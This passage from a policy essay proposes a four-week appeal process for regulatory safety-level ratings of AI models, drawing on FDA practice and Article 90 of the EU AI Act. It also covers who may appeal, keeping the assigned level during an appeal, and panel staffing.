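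The FDA generally doesn't accept internal appeals from outsiders, partly because they are very unlikely to have the information they would need. Outsiders are more likely to have it in AI, because METR, UK AISI and other evaluators may have tested the model themselves.

Article 90 of the *EU AI Act* lets the EU's scientific panel alert the Commission about a model. The panel must give reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. A law on safety levels could go a little further by letting evaluators who had tested the model, and members of the assessor's team who disagreed with the level, ask the appeal panel to review it. Anyone else could send the appeal panel evidence, and the panel would choose which cases to take. A request shouldn't automatically delay a release, because rivals could then easily use requests to obstruct each other. But the panel could order a delay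 if it found a serious reason to think the level was too low.

### An appeal in four weeks

The sequence below is one way to combine the written reasons and early reply used in the European cases with the expert review used by the FDA.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor sends the developer a draft level, its reasons and the test records |
| 5 | The developer replies and points out any errors |
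| 7 | The assessor sets the level, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Deadline for an appeal, which must name the findings in dispute |
| 12 | Three members of a standing panel take the case, and a second team starts rerunning disputed tests |
| 23 | The panel holds a private hearing |
| 28 | The panel confirms the level, changes it or orders more tests, and gives written reasons |
| 58 | Deadline for asking a court to review the decision |

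The level should stand during the appeal, because a developer can loosen safeguards later but can't undo an attack. OpenAI released Astra at Critical, so a high level doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. A developer could release its model with the stricter safeguards and remove them if it won its appeal on day 28. It would lose some customers to unnecessary refusals, but it wouldn't lose all its sales for three weeks.

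Starting earlier could save even more time. In the early-review calendar described above, the assessor finishes its slow capability tests four weeks before release. If it sent the draft level then, the panel could rule around the planned release date. A dispute about whether the safeguards were good enough would come later and probably delay the release.

Eleven days is enough to rerun automated tests and most long cyber tasks, but expert probing in biology takes three weeks. The panel could extend the deadline once, by two weeks, or decide from the existing transcripts. If the panel still missed the deadline, the developer could offer the model to vetted users with the safeguards it had argued for.

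The panel wouldn't need many people. If developers appealed half of the eight full assessments in the costed example, a panel of three spending three weeks on each appeal would need 36 person-weeks a year. The second team would be harder to staff, because the assessor would need the same specialists to assess its next models.

A schedule this tight will produce some wrong decisions. Developers will have only a few days to study the records, and panels will sometimes have to rule without all the evidence they want. A slower process would be fairer to the company that appeals, but the ruling might come after the model was obsolete, as Meta's victory did for Marketplace. Speed seems better, provided that a developer with new evidence can ask the assessor to reconsider at any time, without the EU's six-month wait.
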